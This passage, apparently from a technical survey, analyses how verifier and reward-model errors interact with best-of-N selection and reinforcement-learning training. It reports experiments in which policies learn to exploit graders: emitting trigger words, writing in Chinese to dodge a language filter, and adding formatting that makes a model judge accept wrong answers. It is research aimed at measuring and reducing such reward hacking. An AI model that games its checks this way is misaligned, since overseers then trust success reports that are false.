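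Hiding the generator's name does not guarantee that the assumption holds, because the outputs differ in ways that a list of features may miss. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, sorting answers only by problem would have missed the change from obvious to well-hidden mistakes. Li tested the assumption with the task as the only feature. If a grader's verdict depended only on the task and the true outcome, shuffling the agents' names among trajectories with the same task and outcome would make no systematic difference. All three graders on the coding tasks and all four on the customer-service tasks failed this test.

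Han cites a case that no list of textual features could fix, because only the text's apparent source changed. Tsui (2025) found that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, but caught the same errors when they appeared to come from an outside source.

For each kind of output the new generator produces, the method also needs calibration data with both correct and wrong outputs, and a verifier that accepts the two at different rates. Without these, the success rate cannot be determined from the verdicts. In one example from Ameur and colleagues, the calibration set lacked one kind of trajectory, which made up 20% of the agent's trajectories. The agent's success rate on that kind could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so its overall success rate could be between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true value was 52.5%. Applying the rates from short trajectories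 to the missing kind gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the possible range.

Adding features makes the assumption more plausible but makes it harder to collect enough calibration data. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues sorted trajectories into 48 kinds by length, task family and amount of tool use, and required five correct and five wrong examples of each. With 600 labels, the kinds that met this requirement covered 21% of the new agent's trajectories on average, and with 4,800 labels they covered 80%. The extra labels reduced the average error in the estimated success rate only from 0.188 to 0.077, whereas labelling a random 12% of the new agent's own trajectories by hand reduced it to about 0.02. If the features specified the whole prompt and output, the assumption would hold for any verifier that reads nothing else, but there would be almost no usable calibration data,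 because a long output from a new generator will almost never have appeared in an earlier calibration set.

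## What selecting by the verifier's score does to its error rate

The output distribution can change even when the generator stays the same. Developers often get better answers from a model by drawing many outputs for each prompt and keeping one that the verifier accepts or scores highest. Wrong outputs that pass the verifier are more common among the kept outputs than among the generator's raw outputs. No training takes place, so the size of the effect can be calculated with arithmetic.

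Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, compared how often a model produces a correct answer with how often a selection method picks one. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 128 math problems from the MATH dataset up to 10,000 times each. At least one answer was correct on 82.9% of the problems with 100 draws and on 98.44% with 10,000. They also used majority voting and reward models to pick a single final answer. Between 100 and 10,000 draws, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

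### Keeping an accepted output

Consider one task and a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Let $p$ be the chance that a single draw is correct, and let $\tau$ and $f$ be the verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates on this task. A draw is both correct and accepted with probability $a = \tau p$. It is accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. (Here $s$ is the acceptance probability, not the share of correct outputs as before.) A developer draws $N$ outputs independently and returns a random one of those that pass, or nothing if none pass. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability that this produces a correct output:

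$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one draw passes, and $a/s$ is the verifier's precision on this task. More draws push the bracketed factor towards 1 but don't change $a/s$, so the chance of success can never exceed $a/s$.

On a hard task with $p = 0.01$, a verifier with $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$ has $a = 0.009$ and $s = 0.0585$, so the ceiling is 15%. The same verifier would be 92.5% accurate on a held-out set with equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs.

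| Draws | At least one draw correct | Returned output correct | Returned output wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 38% |
| 50 | 39% | 14.6% | 80% |
| 500 | 99% | 15.4% | 85% |

After 500 draws the generator has almost certainly produced a correct output, and the developer still gets a wrong one 85% of the time.

The ceiling is easier to read as odds. Among outputs that pass, the ratio of correct to wrong is

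$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\tau}{f},$$

which in the example is 1 to 99 multiplied by 18. Halving the false-positive rate doubles these odds and lifts the ceiling to 27%. Removing every false rejection, so that $\tau = 1$, lifts it only to 17%. With many draws, a false rejection mostly costs another draw. With a single draw it costs the answer. Iyengar looked at a model grader that filtered one coding agent's attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Given one attempt per issue, the filter reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it threw out correct fixes and the agent had no second try.

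Averages of the two error rates hide this difference. A verifier with $\tau = 0.85$ and $f = 0$ has the same balanced accuracy as the one in the example, 92.5%, but its ceiling is 100%. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, study a developer who draws until the verifier accepts. When nothing limits how far the selected outputs may differ from the generator's usual ones, their result for the shortfall from perfect accuracy reduces to

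$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{p}{s}\,(\tau-f)\right).$$

The formula depends on the difference $\tau - f$, known as Youden's index, which is balanced accuracy on another scale. It also depends on $f$ through $s$. Both verifiers have an index of 0.85, but $s$ is 0.0585 for one and 0.0085 for the other.

It also follows from the odds that asking for more verdicts on each output raises the ceiling only if it raises $\tau/f$. Iyengar tested this with a pool of eight model graders, drawing one at random for each verdict and taking the majority. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, moving from one verdict to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 0.507 to 0.534 and of correct ones from 0.931 to 0.955. The ratio fell slightly, and success at the task changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight graders, so a majority of nine verdicts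 usually accepted them as well. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and success rose by 4.8 points at 64 draws.

### Answers that pass only after many attempts

On a single task, precision stays the same as the number of draws grows, because $a/s$ does not depend on $N$. An output that passes on the fiftieth draw is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first.

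Across many tasks, precision does fall as the number of draws allowed per task increases. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with $p = 0.5$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.01$, and the verifier in the example checks both. Outputs that pass are correct 95% of the time on easy tasks and 15% of the time on hard ones, whichever draw they come from. A developer who stops at the first accepted output will finish most easy tasks within a few draws, so later acceptances come mainly from hard tasks. Outputs accepted on the first draw are correct 86% of the time, those accepted on the fifth 50%, and those accepted on the tenth 19%. Over all accepted outputs, precision falls from 86% with one draw per task towards 55% with unlimited draws.

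Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same effect in code. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with its original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the reference. A correct program that passed earned one point, a wrong program that passed cost $c$ points, and no answer earned nothing. Writing $q$ for precision, the expected reward on a single task is

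$$\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)\left(q - c(1-q)\right).$$

Every extra draw therefore helps if $q$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$ and hurts if $q$ is below it, so the best number of draws on a single task is either zero or as many as possible. Over the whole benchmark, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number was often below ten, even with free computation. The early draws settled the tasks with precise tests, and later draws added answers to tasks with imprecise tests.

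Stroebl and colleagues also found that many weaker models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o on any budget, because even their programs that passed the tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. The share of passing programs that were wrong was larger for weaker models. Iyengar reanalysed the same samples and reports that the false-positive rate, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with capability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a weak generator's wrong programs rarely pass, but it writes so many of them that they make up a large part of the programs that do. In the odds formula, a stronger generator raises both $p/(1-p)$ and $f$, and in these data the first increase outweighed the second.

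A developer usually does not know $p$ for a given task, so the number of attempts serves as evidence about it. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyze a verifier that accepts every correct answer and has the same false-positive rate on every task. If one answer in $N$ passes, the natural estimate of the pass rate is $1/N$, which includes false positives. With a false-positive rate of 5%, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong on a task where half of the answers pass, and 37% are wrong where one in eight passes. Where one in twenty passes, false positives account for every acceptance. They also prove that the expected share of wrong answers rises with $N$ when $p$ is treated as uncertain instead of as a single estimate.

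The assumption of a constant false-positive rate is doubtful. The model grader that Iyengar studied on software issues was more lenient on easy ones, which would soften the effect. Rao and colleagues therefore checked the assumption by hand. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers to each mathematics problem, and a program compared the final answers with an answer key. They sorted the problems by how many answers it took to get at least one pass and one fail. Three mathematicians with doctorates then re-graded 100 accepted answers from each group. Each answer was re-graded by one mathematician, who did not know which group it came from.

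| Attempts needed | Wrong, by human grading | Wrong, by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wrong, by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large for that. When the two models re-graded 1,000 answers per group, the error rate rose by a similar proportion from a much lower base. Since the program had already matched the final answers to the key, most of these errors must be correct results with faulty or missing reasoning. Someone who cares only about the final answer would count far fewer of them as errors, and the table does not show whether that smaller number also rises with attempts.

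### Keeping the highest-scoring output

In best-of-$N$ sampling, a developer draws $N$ outputs and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Let $p$ be the probability that a single output is correct, and let $A$ be the reward model's pairwise accuracy, which is how often it scores the correct output higher when given one correct and one wrong output to the same prompt. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a gain from the second draw that simplifies to $p(1-p)(2A-1)$, so with two draws, $A$ determines the gain for a given $p$. With more draws, the winner comes from further up the range of scores. $A$ is an average over the whole range, so it no longer determines the gain.

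Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-N as a contest between two maxima. It returns a correct output when the best score among the correct draws beats the best score among the wrong ones. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. The largest of $n$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, so its distance from the mean grows in proportion to the standard deviation. If correct outputs score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, correct outputs tend to win at small $n$ and wrong ones at large $n$. The two maxima draw level at roughly the number of draws $n^*$ for which

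$$\sqrt{2\ln n^*} = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

This is a rough estimate of the crossing, and the best $n$ may differ from it.

The crossing point is very sensitive to the spread of the wrong scores. Suppose the means differ by 1 and $\sigma_c = 1$. If $\sigma_w = 1.2$, the reward model orders 74% of pairs correctly and the crossing is at about 270,000 draws. If $\sigma_w = 1.4$, it orders 72% correctly and the crossing is at about 23 draws. Many benchmarks could not detect this two-point difference in pairwise accuracy, yet the first reward model is safe at any practical $n$ and the second becomes harmful within a few dozen draws.

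Yano and colleagues used six reward models from the top of the *RewardBench 2* ranking to score answers stored by Brown and colleagues, 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and generator. Correct answers had a higher mean score across settings, and wrong answers often had a larger variance, with one reward model as the main exception. The scores only approximately followed bell curves. As N grew, best-of-N accuracy often rose slowly, levelled off or fell, even though the chance that at least one of the N answers was correct kept rising.

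When a verifier gives some outputs the top mark on its scale, best-of-$N$ selection at large $N$ returns one of those outputs, so its accuracy is the share of them that are correct. For example, two graders mark answers from 0 to 10, and the generator is right 30% of the time. Grader A gives a 10 to 10% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, and never gives a 9. Grader B gives a 10 to 1% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, and a 9 to another 9% of correct answers. The two graders agree on all other answers. At any pass mark of 9 or lower, they accept the same shares of correct and wrong answers, and their pairwise accuracies differ by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. But with enough draws, best-of-$N$ is right 81% of the time with grader A and 30% of the time with grader B, which is the generator's accuracy without a grader.

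Statisticians describe this with the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate $T$ against the false-positive rate $F$ as the pass mark moves from strict to lenient. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ROC curve and the generator's own accuracy $p$ determine best-of-N accuracy on a prompt completely:

$$\mathrm{accuracy}_N = 1-(1-p)\,N\int_0^1 \left[(1-p)(1-F)+p\,(1-T(F))\right]^{N-1}dF.$$

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a single draw falls below the pass mark. Raising it to a high power wipes out its contribution everywhere except where it is close to 1, which is at the strict end of the curve. If the curve starts at the origin, best-of-N accuracy approaches

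$$\frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p+(1-p)},$$

where $T'(0)$ is the slope of the curve at zero false positives. This is the earlier odds formula with $T'(0)$ in place of $\tau/f$. The slope is how many times as common the very highest scores are among correct outputs as among wrong ones, 10 for grader A and 1 for grader B. If some correct outputs score above every wrong one, accuracy approaches 100%. Drawing until an output clears a strict pass mark has the same limit. If higher scores are always stronger evidence of correctness, the curve bends only one way and best-of-N never gets worse with more draws. Grader B violates this, because its 9s are better evidence than its 10s, and so do bell curves with a wider spread for wrong answers.

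To test the formula, Dorner and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of a few questions, had language models score them from 0 to 10, and estimated each grader's ROC curve. The formula predicted each grader's best-of-N accuracy closely. They used the same answers to estimate the curves and to simulate best-of-N, so the result confirms the formula but doesn't show how well a curve estimated on one sample predicts accuracy on another. On one question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the graders did almost equally well up to three draws, but their accuracy differed with more. Over the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well as graders at small numbers of draws but not at larger ones.

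A developer cannot get around this by running best-of-N at a small scale and extending the trend. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a verifier's accuracy levels off below 100%, then for any $N$ there are two other verifiers that match its results up to $N$ as closely as one likes, one of which eventually reaches 100% accuracy while the other falls to 0%. Measuring the strict end of the curve directly also takes a large test set, because a pass mark that admits one wrong output in a thousand will admit only about one from a test set with a thousand wrong outputs.

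A selection method that works well on one kind of task may not work well on another. Iyengar compared ways of selecting answers with Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave a correct answer on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% when model graders chose. On GPQA, it gave a correct answer about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when selection used a single grader verdict.

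Raising every output's score by the same amount lets more wrong answers clear a fixed pass mark, but it does not change which output scores highest and is selected. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model cleared a fixed mark more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter model in the same family. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the mark for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, because the larger model's correct and wrong answers had both scored higher.

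### How far selection can raise a rare error

A cruder calculation needs no score distributions. Let $e$ be the probability that a single draw is wrong but accepted. Best-of-N can return such an output only if at least one of the $N$ draws is one, so after selection its probability is at most

$$1-(1-e)^N.$$

The test suite in the first section's example accepted wrong programs with probability 2% under $P$, so with 33 draws the bound on the probability of selecting a wrong program is 49%. If the developer picks at random among the programs that pass, the probability is only about 3%, since 2 in every 62 accepted programs are wrong. But if the developer picks the fastest program that passes, and programs that skip the check for empty input run fastest, then the developer selects a wrong program whenever one passes, and the probability reaches 49%.

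The formula for the best-of-N distribution shows that this worst case is exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that if no two outputs tie, best-of-N returns output $y$ with probability $G^N - H^N$, where $G$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$ and $H$ is the chance that it scores lower. Since $G - H$ is the original probability of $y$, no output becomes more than $N$ times as likely. If the wrong-but-accepted outputs score higher than all other outputs, their best-of-N probabilities sum to $1-(1-e)^N$.

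An experiment by Rao and colleagues comes close to the worst case. They replaced the answer key with "0" on 20% of the training problems, so that on nearly all of those problems only a wrong answer could pass. With two draws per problem, Llama-3.1-8B produced an answer that matched the false key 4.3% of the time, or about 2.2% per draw. At that rate, 16 draws should produce a match 30% of the time. The measured figure was 28.1%, although the models had also been through different training by then.

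The bound is loose when the verifier tends to score its false acceptances below the correct outputs, or when the errors fall on few prompts. If the 2% average comes from 2% of prompts on which every answer is wrong and accepted, the rate stays at 2% after selection. If it comes from 10% of prompts with a 20% rate on each, 33 draws can raise the average to 10% at most. The rate can approach 49% only if the errors are spread evenly across prompts. Using the bound also requires knowing $e$. If people check 300 outputs and find no false acceptances, the true rate could still be about 1%, which 33 draws could raise to 28%.

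Best-of-N is only one way to move an output distribution, and a more general bound uses the KL divergence. This is the average, over outputs of the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each output has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a new distribution lies within $K$ nats of the generator's original one, and let $q$ now be the probability it gives to wrong-but-accepted outputs. Sorting all outputs into two groups, those in this set and those outside it, can only reduce the divergence, so

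$$q\ln\frac{q}{e}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-e}\le K.$$

The terms that do not involve $e$ add up to at least $-\ln 2$, and the remaining term in $1-e$ is never negative. Dropping it and rearranging gives

$$q\le\frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/e)}.$$

For an error with a probability of 0.1% and a budget of 2 nats, the bound is 39%. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 38.6%, and a distribution that reaches it makes every wrong-but-accepted output 386 times as likely and every other output 39% less likely. The short formula is loose for small budgets, where the $\ln 2$ term dominates. At 0.1 nats it gives 11.5%, while the exact inequality gives 3.7%. At zero nats it gives 10%, although the distribution is unchanged and the error's probability is still 0.1%.

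Going through KL divergence gives too loose a bound for best-of-N itself. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the generator is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$ nats, an expression that earlier papers had treated as exact. It is nearly exact when each output is very unlikely, as with long texts, but it can be far too high when the generator already produced the top-scoring output often. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$ (0.69) nats, while the expression grows without limit as $N$ increases.

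Taking the best of 19 draws shifts the output distribution by just under 2 nats of KL divergence. It can raise a 0.1% error rate to 1.9% at most, because it cannot make any output more than 19 times as likely. This limit also follows from the divergence bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). An arbitrary distribution at the same KL divergence could raise the error rate to 39%, because KL divergence limits only the average increase in log-probability and so permits a very large increase on a small set of outputs. A policy that changes through training has no built-in limit on how much more likely an output can become.

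A KL budget low enough to rule out such increases would also limit what the policy can learn, because the same inequality applies to correct outputs. Rao and colleagues use it to calculate how far a policy must move to learn a task. Raising a generator's success rate on a problem from 1 in 16 to 90% takes at least 2.2 nats. On a problem where wrong-but-accepted answers have a probability of 0.1%, a budget of that size is also enough to raise that probability above 40%.

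## How training against a verifier moves outputs into its error set

Best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged, but training changes it in a direction set by the verifier's verdicts. The generator's output distribution therefore comes to depend on the verifier. This differs from giving a blood test to a new group of patients, whose blood does not adapt to the test.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of this kind of dependence in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate and so make default more likely. Their theory also covers people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier, which is closer to what a policy does.

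Training a policy against a verifier $V$ changes its output distribution from $P$ to $P_V$. The verifier's accuracy on the new outputs is the same sum as before, with $P_V$ in place of $P$, so the verifier now affects both the verdicts and the weights. On a fixed distribution, a verifier that corrects some of another's mistakes and adds none is at least as accurate. But when each verifier is measured on outputs from a policy trained against it, the one with the smaller error set can be less accurate, because training may move a larger share of outputs into that set.

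Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the distribution it brings about. If a developer trained a policy against a stable verifier and then refitted the verifier on the policy's outputs, they would get the same verifier back. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the idea to reward models that developers refit between rounds of policy training. Refitting converges quickly to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the outputs. The paper concludes that its setting does not guarantee this convergence.

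### What one training step does

In reinforcement learning, a verifier's accuracy can change during training because its rewards affect which outputs it grades next. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the policy writes a group of outputs for one prompt, and the verifier gives each output a reward, usually 1 or 0. GRPO computes each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the adjusted policy writes the next group.

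Suppose a policy writes eight programs for one prompt, and we check them with the test suite that never tries empty input. Two programs are correct, one crashes on empty input but passes, and five fail. The average reward is 3/8, so before the division each passing program has an advantage of 0.625 and each failing one −0.375. Training therefore gives the wrong program that passed the same weight as each correct one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

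In the simplest model of many such steps, every accepted output for a prompt becomes more likely by the same factor. The table shows how a policy changes under this process on one prompt, with a verifier that accepts every correct output.

| | Before training | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 94% |
| Wrong but accepted | 2% | 6% |
| Wrong and rejected | 68% | almost 0% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | almost 100% |
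| Precision | 94% | 94% |

The false-positive rate rises from 3% to nearly 100% even though the verifier has not changed and the policy is much better than before. The rate rises because training removes the wrong outputs that the verifier catches and leaves the ones it misses. A high false-positive rate late in training therefore shows that more training against the same verifier cannot remove the errors that remain, not that training did harm. Training does harm when wrong outputs that the verifier accepts become more common at the expense of correct ones.

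Over many prompts, precision can fall even when training reinforces every accepted output equally, because a growing share of the accepted outputs comes from prompts on which the policy rarely succeeds. The same shift occurred when a developer kept sampling until an output passed.

### When accepted errors outgrow correct outputs

Real policies do not adjust each output separately. All outputs share the same parameters, so reinforcing one output also raises the probability of others like it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition under which accepted errors gain on correct outputs. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from automatic checks.) They assume that the verifier accepts every correct output and divide outputs into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). Let $q$ be the share of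 accepted outputs that are errors. For each group, let $\bar s$ be the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the group's log-probability fastest. Under idealized, continuous training on the verifier's reward, $q$ grows exactly when

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. Suppose correct answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, and accepted errors are longer still. A policy that learns to write longer answers then produces more correct answers, but its accepted errors increase faster. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so accepted errors contribute more to their own growth as they become more common.

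If a policy has only three possible answers to a prompt, one of each kind, and keeps a separate adjustable score for each, the condition reduces to $q > 1/2$, so whichever accepted answer starts out more likely gains on the other. An error that makes up 6% of the accepted answers would lose share. In the table above, the same error keeps its share because that model spreads reinforcement across outputs differently. The outcome therefore depends on how the learning algorithm and the network carry reinforcement from one output to another, which the verifier's error rates don't measure.

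Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record cannot reveal the growth, because its prompts, outputs and verdicts would look the same whichever accepted outputs were correct. In their experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and reversing the trend required correctness labels from outside the training loop.

Training against a verifier can make an accepted error more common even when the error scores below correct outputs. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies robot-control policies trained on scores that a reward model assigns from camera images. Under weak optimization, a type of outcome becomes more common when its average score exceeds the average of the outcomes it competes with. When the task was to open the middle drawer, the reward model gave successes an average score of 0.64, attempts that opened the wrong drawer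 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Training on these scores raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's true result instead raised successes by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

This reward model would have passed an ordinary accuracy check, since it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved little and scored low. When successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 54%, close to chance. Luo and colleagues used the starting policy's attempts to predict whether such failures would become more common with training, and the prediction held in all nine of their studies. They made seven of the nine predictions before training.

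### Planted errors in arithmetic

Random errors cannot grow in this way, because their rates are the same on every output distribution. No feature of a wrong output makes the verifier more likely to accept it, so training has no such feature to reinforce. The average reward is FPR for a wrong output and TPR for a correct one. Subtracting the group average removes what the two rewards share, so the policy still learns from the true difference between correct and wrong outputs, multiplied by TPR − FPR.

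Egashira and colleagues tested this contrast by adding both kinds of error to an otherwise exact verifier. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew the right answer. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Each step used four answers to each of 64 problems. They then tested each model on 500 new problems.

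| What the verifier did wrong | Qwen3-1.7B, % correct | OLMo3-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepted a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejected a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
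| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's accuracy by a few points and OLMo's by up to 13.5, a drop that Egashira and colleagues describe as delayed learning. The verifier that accepted near misses did more harm. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, so almost every answer earned the reward and the policy had little left to learn from. Accuracy levelled off but did not fall, because near misses come from mostly sound arithmetic.

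The two keywords had very different effects, although the planted rule was the same. With "Certainly", the models began their answers with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", they learned to write something like Python code and put an arbitrary number in the answer box. In both cases the models learned a style of answering associated with the keyword, rather than just adding the word to their usual answers, and the "python" style was useless for arithmetic.

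To measure how well such a manner fits the task, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. It is the average advantage that outputs containing $t$ would have if an error-free verifier gave the rewards:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage under the true verdicts. They then took three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's outputs and trained a separate model with each of about 60 phrases as the trigger. These four illustrate the pattern.

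| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions without answering. Less common phrases with a negative advantage tended to disappear, because correct answers seldom contained them. Whether or not they were common at first, phrases with a positive advantage spread alongside correct answers, and accuracy levelled off below its normal peak.

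Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, summarize the result as a loss of accuracy that follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product does not rank the four phrases by the damage they did. "Let me verify" has a product of −0.008 and barely reduced accuracy, while "add the first", at +0.011, reduced it by about 20 points. Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately. The phrases they tried all appeared in at least 5% of outputs, so the experiment does not cover rarer triggers.

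The size of the error set predicted the harm from training poorly. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, so its false-positive rate was lower at the start. The rate still rose close to 1 during training, and the trained models were worse than those trained with the full range, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a two-sided range keeps the policy's estimates centred on the right answer, while a one-sided range pushes them steadily too high or too low.

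Wrongful rejections, by contrast, became less common. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, its false-negative rate began near 1 and fell quickly, because the policies learned to avoid the rejections. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated English words that made the language-detection software misclassify its answers. Both later improved at arithmetic. Training thus moves outputs out of the verifier's wrongful rejections and into its wrongful acceptances, provided that some correct outputs on those prompts still earn the reward.

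### Errors that training does not reach

Training can only reinforce an error that the policy sometimes makes. Egashira and colleagues planted a flaw in the verifier that ruined two of the three models they trained. The other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already followed instructions before training and never wrote "python" during it. The flaw therefore produced no false positives, and training went as well as with a perfect verifier.

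Policies had trouble learning to exploit some verifier errors even when their outputs triggered them. A verifier that accepted any answer whose length fell within a set range mostly kept a false-positive rate below 0.3, presumably because a policy has only loose control over the length of its answers. The rate was higher when the range was wide or lay near 300 tokens, the length answers converged to under normal training. Models also exploited triggers less when the reward was unreliable. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, the models learned slowly but did not fully collapse, and at 50% they did not exploit it.

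Chance also matters. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs that combined four models with four mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B answered factual questions and GPT-4o compared the answers with a reference. At about step 400, the share of answers GPT-4o marked correct on a separate test jumped from about 5% to about 95%. At the end of training, on a fixed sample of 150 questions from that test, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Qwen3-4B had started to add headings, bullet points and sections of "key context".

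GPT-4o had the same weakness in the other 15 runs. When Su had the other models' answers rewritten with headings and bullets, without changing their content, the share that GPT-4o marked correct rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. Only one of the 16 policies found this style during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with similarly uneven results, in which researchers planted eight biases in model graders. Policies exploited six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

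### A model trained on its own verdicts

The planted errors were simple rules, but Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the same movement with a model grader whose errors nobody had designed. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems from GSM8K and then judged its own answers. Zhou used direct preference optimization to train it to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. The model had to reply in a fixed format with little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou checked the final answers against an answer key that neither the training nor the grader used.

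After two rounds, the share of answers that the grader accepted on the 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The grader's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91. In the simple model of equal pushes, this rate rises because correct answers replace rejected errors. Here the number of wrong answers barely changed, but the grader accepted more of them. When Zhou ran the same training with the answer key as the reward, the grader's figures did not inflate, so training on its verdicts caused the rise.

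Graders that had played no part in training also accepted more of the wrong answers after it. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 76% to 92%. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones. When Zhou trained against the three graders together, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%.

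Changing the grading procedure reduced false acceptances far more than adding graders did. When Zhou told the grader to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When the grader had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, with the policy's answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. That test used 128 problems, so 1.2% is about one accepted wrong answer. On the full test set, a grader that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer also accepted about 1%, and the rate did not rise with training.

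Zhou's explanation is that a grader with its own independent answer accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here, however persuasive the policy's answer becomes. The method works only if the grader can solve the problems. On programming tasks, where Zhou selected among outputs without training, answering first made the smallest grader worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

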